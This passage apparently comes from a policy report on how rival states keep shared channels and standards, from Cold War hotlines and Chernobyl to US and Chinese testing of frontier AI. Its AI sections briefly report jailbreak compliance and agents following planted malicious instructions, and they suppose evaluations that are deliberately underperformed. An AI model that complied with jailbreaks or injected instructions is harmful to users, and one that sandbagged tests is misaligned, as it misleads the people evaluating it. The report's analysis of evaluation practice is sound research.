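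The centres opened less than four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so most of their record comes from afterwards. Under the New START treaty on strategic weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. In their study of the 1967 war, Simon and Simon count only 11 known episodes in which either leader used the hotline during the Cold War.

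### Did the channels prevent a war?

Nobody can measure the most important effect of these channels, because nobody can observe the crises that would have happened without them. The hotline's effect is the hardest to judge. Simon and Simon chose two wars in which the superpowers avoided a clash, and they acknowledge that deterrence, the balance of forces and pressure on allies also help to explain both outcomes. Historians can show that leaders found the hotline useful but not that it kept the peace, because there are so few cases and no two similar crises differed only in whether a hotline existed.

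The evidence is better for incidents at sea, because they were common enough to count. The fall from a hundred to forty coincided with a general easing of tension, which might have calmed the navies without any agreement. But relations became much worse in the early 1980s, and in 1985 Lehman said that incidents were still far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This suggests that the agreement had an effect of its own, although the evidence comes from an official whose navy helped to run the system.

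Pedrozo suggests that the agreement suited these two navies because both operated around the world and wanted free access to the oceans, and because the Soviet Navy gained prestige from being treated as the US Navy's equal. Rivals with less in common might get less from the same agreement.

### Sixty-eight hours after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The plant's managers first told their superiors that the reactor was intact, so even a foreign ministry willing to warn other countries would have had little to report that morning. By evening, investigators from Moscow had seen that the reactor was destroyed. The next afternoon the authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the plant, but they still told other countries nothing while the wind carried radioactive material north-west towards Scandinavia.

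On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station, north of Stockholm. The Swedes first suspected a leak at the plant, but then monitoring stations elsewhere reported similar readings. The mixture of radioactive elements suggested a damaged reactor, and the weather pointed to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they had no information.

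At nine that evening, Moscow time, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few short sentences admitting that an accident at Chernobyl had damaged a reactor. It did not include radiation levels or when the accident had happened. The explosion had occurred almost 68 hours earlier, and the alarm at Forsmark about 12 hours earlier.

The first days after a reactor accident matter a great deal because iodine-131, one of the most harmful substances in the radioactive cloud, loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Children absorb it mainly through fresh milk, and it collects in the thyroid gland. Parents who are warned in time can prevent much of the harm by changing what their children drink and giving them iodine tablets.

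### What governments then agreed to report

Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May, when he called for an international system for prompt warnings. Experts drafted a treaty in Vienna that summer under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation. They could work quickly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States, the Soviet Union and China signed it that day, and it took effect a month later.

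A government must "forthwith" notify the countries that might be affected when an accident under its jurisdiction releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. It can do this directly or through the IAEA. The duty covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and transport, whether a state or a private company runs them. The government first reports the nature, time and place of the accident. It then supplies what it knows about the probable cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures, and keeps this information up to date. Each country names a contact point that is available at all hours.

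The drafters left several things out:

- Governments need not report accidents with nuclear weapons. They may do so voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said that they would.
- An accident that endangers only a country's own people does not trigger the duty, and neither does a near miss.
- The convention sets no deadline in hours and no radiation level above which a release counts as significant.
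- No inspector checks whether a government has reported, and no penalty follows if it has not.

An early test came within days, when an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda on 3 October 1986. By the next day Gorbachev had told Reagan about it and assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The new convention was not yet in force and did not oblige him to report a military accident. The 1971 agreement arguably did, and he also had a reputation to repair after Chernobyl.

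In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility and no government reported an accident. The levels that reached other countries were too low to harm anyone's health, and without a set threshold for reporting, a government could argue that it had no duty to report them.

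### A scale for the public and a club for the operators

The convention set out when governments had to notify each other of an accident, but it gave the public no way to judge how bad the accident was. In 1990 the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western countries, introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Assessors consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. An event that releases no radioactive material can therefore rate a 2 or a 3, so the scale also covers near misses that the convention omits.

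Each country rates its own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, raised it to 5 within a week, and a month after the accident raised it to 7, the same as Chernobyl. The Japanese authorities had to estimate the radioactive release while the reactors were still out of control. The ratings are meant to simplify an emergency for the public, but they can mislead people who take the first one as final.

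The companies and ministries that ran nuclear reactors drew a different conclusion from Chernobyl. In 1983, while starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania, Soviet engineers found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. Nobody corrected the flaw, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was. A prompt warning to Sweden after the accident would not have fixed this. Operators of other reactors of the same design needed the information in 1983, three years before the accident.

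In May 1989 nuclear plant operators from both blocs met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which set up regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow. Members report faults and mistakes to one another, and teams of experienced staff from other companies visit each plant to review how people there work. The American nuclear industry had created a similar body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

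Nuclear operators had a commercial reason to help even their foreign competitors. An accident at one plant can turn voters against all of them, as happened in Italy, where a referendum in 1987 led the country to abandon nuclear power. WANO also keeps its reviews confidential, so a manager can admit a mistake without the press or a regulator learning of it. But this confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a member, such as the company that ran Fukushima, has acted on the advice.

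### Who should be on the line

These arrangements connect people with different knowledge and powers. A head of government can order a fleet to turn round but may know almost nothing about a fault in a warning computer. The duty officer in a risk reduction centre can pass on a notice within minutes but has no power to negotiate. A reactor operator may recognise a dangerous fault years before an accident but cannot speak for the state. Chernobyl required all three kinds of contact. Operators should have shared information about the flaw in the control rods, an office should have sent out the warning, and a leader had to overrule the habit of secrecy.

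A line that carries routine traffic has a practical advantage over one reserved for emergencies, because staff find faults in the equipment and ambiguities in the forms on ordinary days. The hotline's hourly tests checked the machines and their operators but gave the leaders no practice. When Carter tried to use the line more freely, by sending Brezhnev a message about arms talks in March 1977, the Soviets were alarmed and privately asked him not to do it again, because they wanted the hotline kept for emergencies. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, find that Carter started all six hotline exchanges during his presidency, and that none concerned a crisis likely to lead to nuclear war between the superpowers. A staffed centre avoids causing such alarm because its messages are routine.

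Sceptics object that a rival can lie over any hotline. On 29 December 1979 Carter used the hotline to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that they had come at the request of the Afghan government. Soviet forces had killed the Afghan president two days earlier, and Carter noted in the margin that the leaders who had supposedly made the request were dead. He then called the reply false on television, which broke the understanding that hotline messages were private. Simon and Simon suspect that Kosygin's first message in 1967 was a diversion, drafted before the war to give the Arab armies more time. Their evidence is circumstantial. Kosygin had inspected the equipment beforehand, and his message lacked urgency and did not mention the fighting in Syria and Jordan. A slow and poorly informed leadership might have written the same message.

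A crisis line can also go unused, as American officials now complain about their lines with China. Neither side used the US-Soviet hotline for more than three weeks in May and early June 1967, while the Middle East moved towards war. Johnson wrote to Kosygin through ordinary channels on 28 May and received no answer. The Soviet leadership had the means to reply, so better equipment would not have helped.

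Defenders of these channels can reply that regular use reduces both problems, though it cannot remove them. People who exchange notices every day learn what a normal one looks like, so a missing or unusual one stands out. The most useful messages are also ones the receiver can check. Moscow could ask its own ships about Johnson's carriers and compare a missile launch notice with its own radar data. Carter rejected Brezhnev's claim about Afghanistan as soon as he compared it with what he already knew.

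Familiar channels are also easier to adapt. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the risk reduction centres for warnings about cyber incidents. In October 2016 President Barack Obama warned Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists this as a use of the hotline, but press reports at the time said the message went through the new cyber channel. The naval reviews also continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The two navies held one in Washington in July 2019, five years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement*.

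## Why do some shared standards survive political crises?

In October 1960, at a tense time in the Cold War, delegates from both blocs redefined the metre. In July 1966, when East–West relations were calmer, European governments failed to agree on a colour television system. Hostility between governments therefore only partly explains which standards last. Their survival also depends on how much each side gains by matching the other, and whether it could gain more by cheating.

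### Matching a rival and trusting one

Game theorists describe such choices with payoff tables. In the invented tables below, each cell lists side A's payoff first and side B's second, and higher numbers are better.

In a coordination problem, each side does best by doing the same as the other. Two laboratories that want to compare results, and don't mind which method they use, are in this position:

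| | B uses method 1 | B uses method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses method 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses method 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both use method 1, neither gains by switching alone. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such an agreement self-enforcing, because a state that abandons it hurts itself at once, even if nobody retaliates. One of his examples is air traffic control, where pilots and controllers from different countries can always fall back on English.

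In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would rather that neither cheated. Limits on weapons often work like this:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cheating whatever B does, getting 3 instead of 2 if B complies and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they would have got 2 each if both had complied. Stein concludes that states in this position need formal arrangements to catch cheats and make members comply.

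Repetition can help, because a side that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each side values the next round's payoff at a fraction *d* of this round's, and stops complying for good once it discovers cheating. Each side gets 2 per round while both comply. A side that cheats gets 3 per round until the other notices, then 1 per round. If the other side takes *n* rounds to notice, complying is at least as good as cheating only when *d*^*n* is at least ½. With *d* at 0.9, that is true if cheating is discovered within six rounds, but not if it takes seven. Stein doubts that states can often rely on this without a formal agreement, since the stakes are high and a state that trusts the wrong rival may not survive to retaliate.

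Many arguments over standards fit neither table. Both sides want a common standard, but each prefers its own:

| | B uses A's standard | B uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Stephen Krasner, in *Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991), argued that most disputes over global communications were about which deal to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which neither side can gain more unless the other loses. The more powerful states usually got the deal they preferred. Where no state could settle the matter alone, as with the division of radio frequencies, states created international rules and changed them when the balance of power changed.

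The zeros in this table matter. If going separate ways were worth 1.5 to each side instead of 0, each would rather split than accept the other's standard, so each would insist on its own. They would get 3 in total, although a common standard would give them 4. The side whose standard was adopted could still make a deal worthwhile for both by paying the other 1, which would leave each with 2.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting problems into coordination problems or prisoner's dilemmas. Almost every agreement can take several forms, so states first have to bargain over which one to adopt, and then usually have to enforce it. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more to lose by cheating, which makes enforcement easier. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with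 those terms for years, and this can make bargaining harder.

### What experts can add

Governments often don't know what they want on technical questions and need advice. Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, argued that networks of experts can then influence what governments see as their interests. He called such a network an epistemic community. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, ways of judging whether a claim is true, and a practical aim. They can become influential by advising governments and by taking posts in ministries and international secretariats.

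The seismologists who studied Soviet nuclear tests fit Haas's description of an expert network fairly well, since those in both blocs judged evidence in much the same way. Yet the US Air Force's own panel backed only about half the correction to Soviet readings that the data suggested. Haas allows for such disappointments, writing that national and international power still limits what expert networks can achieve.

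*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collects harsher criticisms. David Toke and Ronald Krebs think scholars have exaggerated experts' influence by assuming that experts can easily reach decision-makers. Toke adds that governments may understand a crisis better than their advisers do. Krebs suspects that some experts are serving their careers or their countries. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argue that experts have to bargain and build coalitions like everyone else, in which case their knowledge may not be why they prevail. Dunlop also complains that Haas never made clear which of the four shared traits matters most.

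Cross argues that expert communities can be strong or weak, and expects the more united ones to be more persuasive. Other studies that Cross reviews suggest that experts do best when they join the debate early, when they can offer respected quantitative data, and when governments are uncertain. Metrologists have plenty of such data, but so did the television engineers of the 1960s, so data alone is not enough to keep a standard shared.

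### How Europe split over colour television

By 1965 Europe had three colour television systems to choose from. The American one, NTSC, sent its colour signals together. The French SECAM sent them alternately and used a memory device in each set to combine them. West Germany's PAL reversed part of the signal on every other line so that colour errors largely cancelled out. According to Time's *Europe*, NTSC's competitors said only 5% of the parts differed between the systems.

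*The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)* describes how the International Radio Consultative Committee, part of the UN's telecommunications agency, tried to find a common colour television system. Engineers produced nearly 200 research reports in almost two years. But two days before the decisive meeting opened in Vienna in March 1965, France and the Soviet Union announced that they would cooperate on SECAM. At the meeting, 22 delegations supported SECAM, 12 supported PAL and 6 supported NTSC. The committee could only recommend a standard, so even a clear majority was not binding.

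A month before countries met in Oslo for a last attempt to agree on a colour television standard, Stuart Hood's *The Colour War* (1966) called the hope of agreement fragile because earlier meetings had failed. France and the Soviet Union offered a compromise, but France did little to promote it. West Germany and Britain, which wanted to start colour broadcasts in the autumn of 1967, said it was still at the laboratory stage. The compromise got three votes, while the latest version of SECAM got 15 and PAL got 12. Time's *Electronics Incompatibly Split* reported that the Soviet Union and nine other communist countries had chosen SECAM, while most of Western Europe had chosen PAL.

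French officials had reasons to prefer separate standards to a shared PAL standard. An adviser to the information minister wrote in 1965 that West German factories made television sets 25 to 30% more cheaply than French ones, so a common system would expose French makers to direct competition. The government also wanted an independent electronics industry after the main French computer maker, Bull, had to accept an American partner. The same adviser hoped that Soviet support would bring the communist countries into the French system and that East Germany's choice would then draw in West Germany and break up the PAL camp, but West Germany did not follow.

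The PAL camp also made commercial bargains. West German manufacturers at first preferred NTSC, the system already used in the United States. Walter Bruch, PAL's inventor, won them over partly by promising a licence fee of only 0.3% of the net price. His employer, Telefunken, won over the Netherlands through a deal with Philips, the country's dominant electronics company. Such compensation worked within the PAL camp, but nobody found a payment large enough to unite it with the rival camp.

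The cost is hard to reduce to one figure. French manufacturers had to build different sets for export, and their new customers in the East made their own sets and paid no licence fees. In 1967 French sets cost 80% more than West German ones, but SECAM can't have caused much of that gap, since colour broadcasting had barely begun. France's older black-and-white standard, which few other countries used, contributed more. By 1975 integrated circuits let Philips's French subsidiary make sets that received both colour systems, though viewers still paid for the extra parts.

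The French industry also gained a good deal from the split. France earned 500 million francs from SECAM patents after spending 100 million on research, partly because PAL used some of the same patents. Imports supplied only 6% of the colour sets sold in France in 1970 and 19% in 1976. French makers still dominated their home market in 1984, after Japanese companies had overrun other European markets.

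Fearon's argument explains why both sides bargained so hard. A television set lasted about ten years, and a country that changed its standard would make millions of sets useless. By contrast, the metrologists who redefined the metre in 1960 chose a number of wavelengths that matched its old length, so existing rulers could still be used.

The split is some evidence against relying on experts to settle such matters, but the delegations were hardly the united community that Cross has in mind. They included diplomats and company employees as well as engineers, and many of the engineers worked for companies with patents at stake. The systems were also so similar that the delegates had little technical reason to overrule the politicians.

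### China's wireless standard

In 2003 China issued its own security standard for wireless networks, WAPI, and planned to make it compulsory within about a year. China had a good technical argument for a new standard, because cryptographers had broken WEP, Wi-Fi's existing protection, in 2001. But China kept WAPI's encryption method secret, and foreign companies could use it only by working with designated Chinese firms, some of them competitors. Choosing a common standard was a coordination problem, but using WAPI could also mean trusting a competitor with technical details.

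Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. Senior American officials protested in March 2004, and the following month Beijing agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. China then took WAPI to the international standards bodies and published the encryption method in early 2006. In March 2006, the bodies' members rejected WAPI in favour of 802.11i, a Wi-Fi security fix from a US-based engineering association. Chinese officials complained that the process had been unfair. This fits Krasner's account, because the side with more allies and more equipment already in use got its standard.

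China kept using Wi-Fi while maintaining WAPI at home. From 2009, regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhones officially sold in China, in October 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and a version with both Wi-Fi and WAPI arrived the next year. Manufacturers had to add and test a feature that hardly anyone outside China used. The cost per phone was small, which may be why both sides accepted the requirement.

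### How international bodies treated Russia after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was a much harsher test of shared standards than the television and wireless splits, which were not caused by a war. International bodies responded to the invasion very differently.

The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, expelled Russia on 16 March 2022. Its statute allows it to remove a member that seriously violates its principles. The metric treaty's rules don't allow this, although members can exclude a state for not paying its dues, as they did with Venezuela in 2018.

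The Arctic Council came close to a suspension. Its eight member states decide by consensus, so the other seven could not vote out Russia, which also held the chair. Instead, the seven announced in a joint statement on 3 March 2022 that they were temporarily pausing their participation in all meetings. In June they resumed projects that did not involve Russia. Norway took over the chair in May 2023, and in February 2024 all eight agreed that the expert working groups could meet again online.

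The International Space Station kept operating after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its Russian section supplies most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and its American section supplies most of the electricity. In July 2022 NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, agreed to keep flying each other's astronauts. That same month NASA publicly rebuked Russia for using the station to promote the war, and the new head of Roscosmos said Russia would leave after 2024. But in April 2023 NASA announced that Russia had committed to the station until at least 2028. The European Space Agency also stayed, but it ended a joint Mars mission with Russia even though the European rover was ready to fly.

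ITER, the fusion reactor in France, also kept Russia as a partner. Its seven partners contribute mostly parts rather than cash, so removing one would leave the reactor missing components. A Russian-built magnet about nine metres across reached the site in February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine.

Russia kept its membership and its vote under the metric treaty during the war in Ukraine. In November 2022 the treaty's General Conference decided to stop adding, by 2035, the leap seconds that occasionally keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. Russia opposed that date on technical grounds, because its satellite navigation system relies on leap seconds.

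A harmless subject was not enough to protect a body. The Arctic Council deals with the environment and development, and its founding declaration rules out military security, yet seven members stopped taking part within eight days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Leaving did them little practical harm, since no spacecraft or reactor depended on the next meeting, while sitting under a Russian chairman would have been embarrassing. The experts also returned before the ministers did. But the practical harm of leaving doesn't explain every decision. The European Space Agency gave up years of work on its Mars mission, and CERN ended its agreement with Russia despite losing equipment and staff.

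### The cases that histories leave out

Most of the arrangements in this history lasted at least for a while. Proposals that fail in committee are harder to study because they may leave only a single memo, while lasting institutions keep archives and publish anniversary volumes. Cross notes that research on epistemic communities also relies mostly on single case studies.

Studying only the arrangements that survived a crisis can be misleading. Suppose rival states set up 100 arrangements, 90 run by technical experts and 10 by diplomats, and half of each group survive a crisis. A historian who looks only at the 50 survivors finds that experts ran 45 of them and may conclude that expert control protects institutions, even though both groups survived at the same rate.

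Governments may give rivals a place only in bodies where little is at stake. Those bodies would probably survive under almost any design, so a historian might credit their design when the low stakes explain their survival.

To draw a fair sample, researchers would first list every shared standard that rival states seriously proposed in some period, before looking at how each turned out. The list would include failed proposals, bodies that split and agreements that governments quietly stopped using. In satellite communications, for example, the Soviet bloc set up Intersputnik in 1971 as an alternative to the American-led Intelsat. It would also include bodies that never faced a crisis, since some might have collapsed in one. Researchers would record how much each side stood to gain or lose at the outset, because anyone who already knows that a standard succeeded may assume the stakes were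 always low.

Nobody appears to have assembled such a sample for technical standards between rivals. The counterexamples of PAL and WAPI show that technical standards can split without a war, but this report includes them because they are famous failures, so they don't show how often such splits happen.

### Methods, results and limits in AI

Agreeing on how to run an AI evaluation at first looks like the two laboratories' coordination problem. If American and Chinese testers report attempts, token limits and scoring in the same way, each can interpret the other's results. A tester who secretly drops the agreed format only makes their own report harder to use.

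Revealing results is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would like to see the other's worst findings and keep its own private, since a finding may expose a weakness or show how far ahead its companies are. Limits on what companies may train or release create the same dilemma. If only one side adopts them, it may fall permanently behind.

A sceptic can object that even test methods give somebody an advantage. If regulators write a test into law and customers demand a pass, the country that designed the test has shaped both the rules and the market. Its companies can start preparing for the test before others do, and its laboratories already have the software and trained staff. High scores on tests of dangerous abilities can bring restrictions, so each side would prefer tasks on which its own models appear less dangerous. China's experience with WAPI gives it reason to suspect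 standards shaped mostly by American companies, and American officials could make the same complaint about standards shaped by Chinese companies.

This objection is strong, but unlike with television sets, nobody has to throw anything away to use a second AI test. A laboratory can run two methods on the same open-weight model and publish both scores, much as the later French sets received both colour systems. This takes computing power and staff time. Unfortunately, it also makes a split easier to live with, so neither side has much reason to give up its own method. If Fearon is right, governments would probably bargain less fiercely over a standard that expired after a year or two than over one they expected to keep.

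Enforcement becomes harder once governments act on the scores. A laboratory could follow the agreed method exactly but put little effort into drawing out a model's best performance, and its low score would accurately record a weak attempt. A rival might need many rounds of testing to notice, and slow detection makes cooperation collapse in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, in nuclear testing, the correction to Soviet readings mattered far more to governments once they had a 150-kiloton limit to enforce.

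## Who evaluates frontier AI today, and who works with whom?

AI companies run most of the tests on their own models. Since late 2023, governments have also set up institutes to test advanced AI. Nine countries and the European Union now work together in a network that does not include China. China's own testers are spread across research laboratories, a consultancy and several standards committees. American officials regularly publish tests of Chinese models, while most published Chinese tests of American models come from researchers outside government.

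### A network without China

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network still has the same ten members.

China had no national institute to send in 2024, which may help explain its absence that year. In February 2025, just before a global AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted this as a bid for inclusion after the network had left China out. The lack of a Chinese counterpart can no longer explain China's absence.

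In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Others noticed that the new name left out "Safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain's institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name that February, and Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had dropped the word from the American institute's name in June. According to MeriTalk, he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators.

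CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* takes the new name more literally, as a move towards rigorous, comparable measurement. Both readings have some support. The order of events suggests that the network followed Washington and London in dropping "safety" from its name, especially since the Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean institutes still have the word in theirs. But the network's work also became more technical, and in 2026 its members completed a guide to comparable testing. Laboratories can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how much is too much. In principle, China could join a network focused on measurement more easily than a safety alliance, but the members have shown no sign of inviting it.

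### The American centre and its unpublished framework

The American member has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", and federal agencies began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. All its evaluations of Chinese models so far carry the previous name, CAISI.

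The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates "adversary" systems and looks for back doors in them. Its duties include working with NIST staff to secure American dominance of international standards, a goal the Commerce Department had already set in 2025. A Chinese delegate who reads this may reasonably wonder whether an American proposal for a common test is meant to measure AI systems or to give the United States an advantage.

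On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a separate voluntary framework for testing the most advanced American models before release. Companies may give security agencies early access for up to 30 days (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), but the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. The tests measure hacking ability, and the announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026).

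Very little else is public. An official did not immediately tell Rozen which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework. The White House had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

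Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models to answer them. That risk doesn't explain hiding the metrics or the reporting rules. Allies and rivals can't copy a method they can't read, so the framework currently contributes nothing to a shared standard.

The framework is also less voluntary than it sounds. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. In October, the legal site Lawfare described the overall result as a de facto licensing system.

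### Who tests in China

China has no single equivalent of CAISI. CnAISDA calls itself an association in English, but its Chinese name means "research network", which describes it better. It links institutions such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which do most of the research. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence pivotal but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, also describes obstacles to turning the association's expertise into real influence.

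CnAISDA does give foreigners an organization in China to talk to. Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, AIIG, describes a workshop with more than 70 Chinese and international participants, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. All four countries belong to the network that China has not joined. CnAISDA said it would continue research on evaluating frontier AI and promote safety standards.

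Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, in July 2025. It sets two kinds of threshold for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. A red line marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. The framework is advice, so a Chinese company that continues developing or deploying a model past a red line does not break the law by doing so.

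Since November 2025, Concordia AI has also run a platform that tests models from leading Chinese, American and European developers for risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. It assesses a model's capabilities together with how well its safeguards work, because a capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may be less risky than a weaker one that refuses nothing.

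The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, launched a series of AI safety tests in April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists five categories in the latest round: models, development platforms, applications, security tools that use AI, and infrastructure. These include tests of coding models and AI smartphones. ChinAI had compared three Chinese evaluations the year before and found that CAICT's clearly stood out for its regular updates. CAICT's tests are broader than CAISI's and closer to product certification.

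Two standards committees also matter. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, writes the national AI Safety Governance Framework, whose 2025 revision covers problems from data leaks to weapons and loss of human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that China's internet regulator uses the framework's annual updates to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the other committee, SAC/SC42, has made a benchmark for evaluating large models one of its priorities for 2026. SESEC also notes that the committee's newest priorities lean towards commercial value.

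Chinese testers may lack computing power as well as a central institute. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation among the uses for which China is short of advanced chips. A laboratory with too few chips will probably use the ones it has for training first.

### Which risks each side tests for

| Risk | CAISI | Chinese testers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Scores in every published evaluation of a Chinese model | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
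| Biological weapons | Tests of whether models answer sensitive questions | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
| Chemical weapons | Part of its remit | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
| Hijacking of AI agents by hidden instructions | Yes | Not a separate area in the Shanghai framework |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Not in its evaluations of Chinese models | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
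| Deception, self-replication and other loss of control | Not in its evaluations of Chinese models | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
| Political content | Counts Communist Party narratives | Official standards require models to refuse forbidden topics |

The lists overlap on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. CAISI and the Chinese researchers differ most on loss of control, but the gap between the blocs is smaller because Britain's institute does study it. People in China outside the laboratories also worry about loss of control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements, including one that warns of human extinction. MIRI, an American research group, campaigns for international limits on AI and was looking for promising signs, so its collection is better evidence that such views exist in China than that they prevail there.

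Both sides test models on political content, but they want opposite results. CAISI marks a model down for repeating the Chinese government's positions. Under requirements TC260 issued in 2024, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, including ones that could incite subversion of the state, and no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions. A Chinese developer cannot satisfy both testers with one model. Negotiators who wanted a common test would have to leave out political content, as IIASA's founders left out military research.

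### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI published six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them jointly with Britain. The first compared three models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

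CAISI next evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the model scored 40% on a set of hacking challenges, well behind GPT-5's 73.5%, but was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics test. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and explained its method more fully. It combined the scores using item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of their questions at the same time. Each AI model takes the place of a student. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

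*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93% of the time.

By this measure DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. But the formula gives a stronger model the same advantage in odds on every task, and the scores that CAISI (2026) published look much less even:

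| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Postgraduate science | 90% | 96% |
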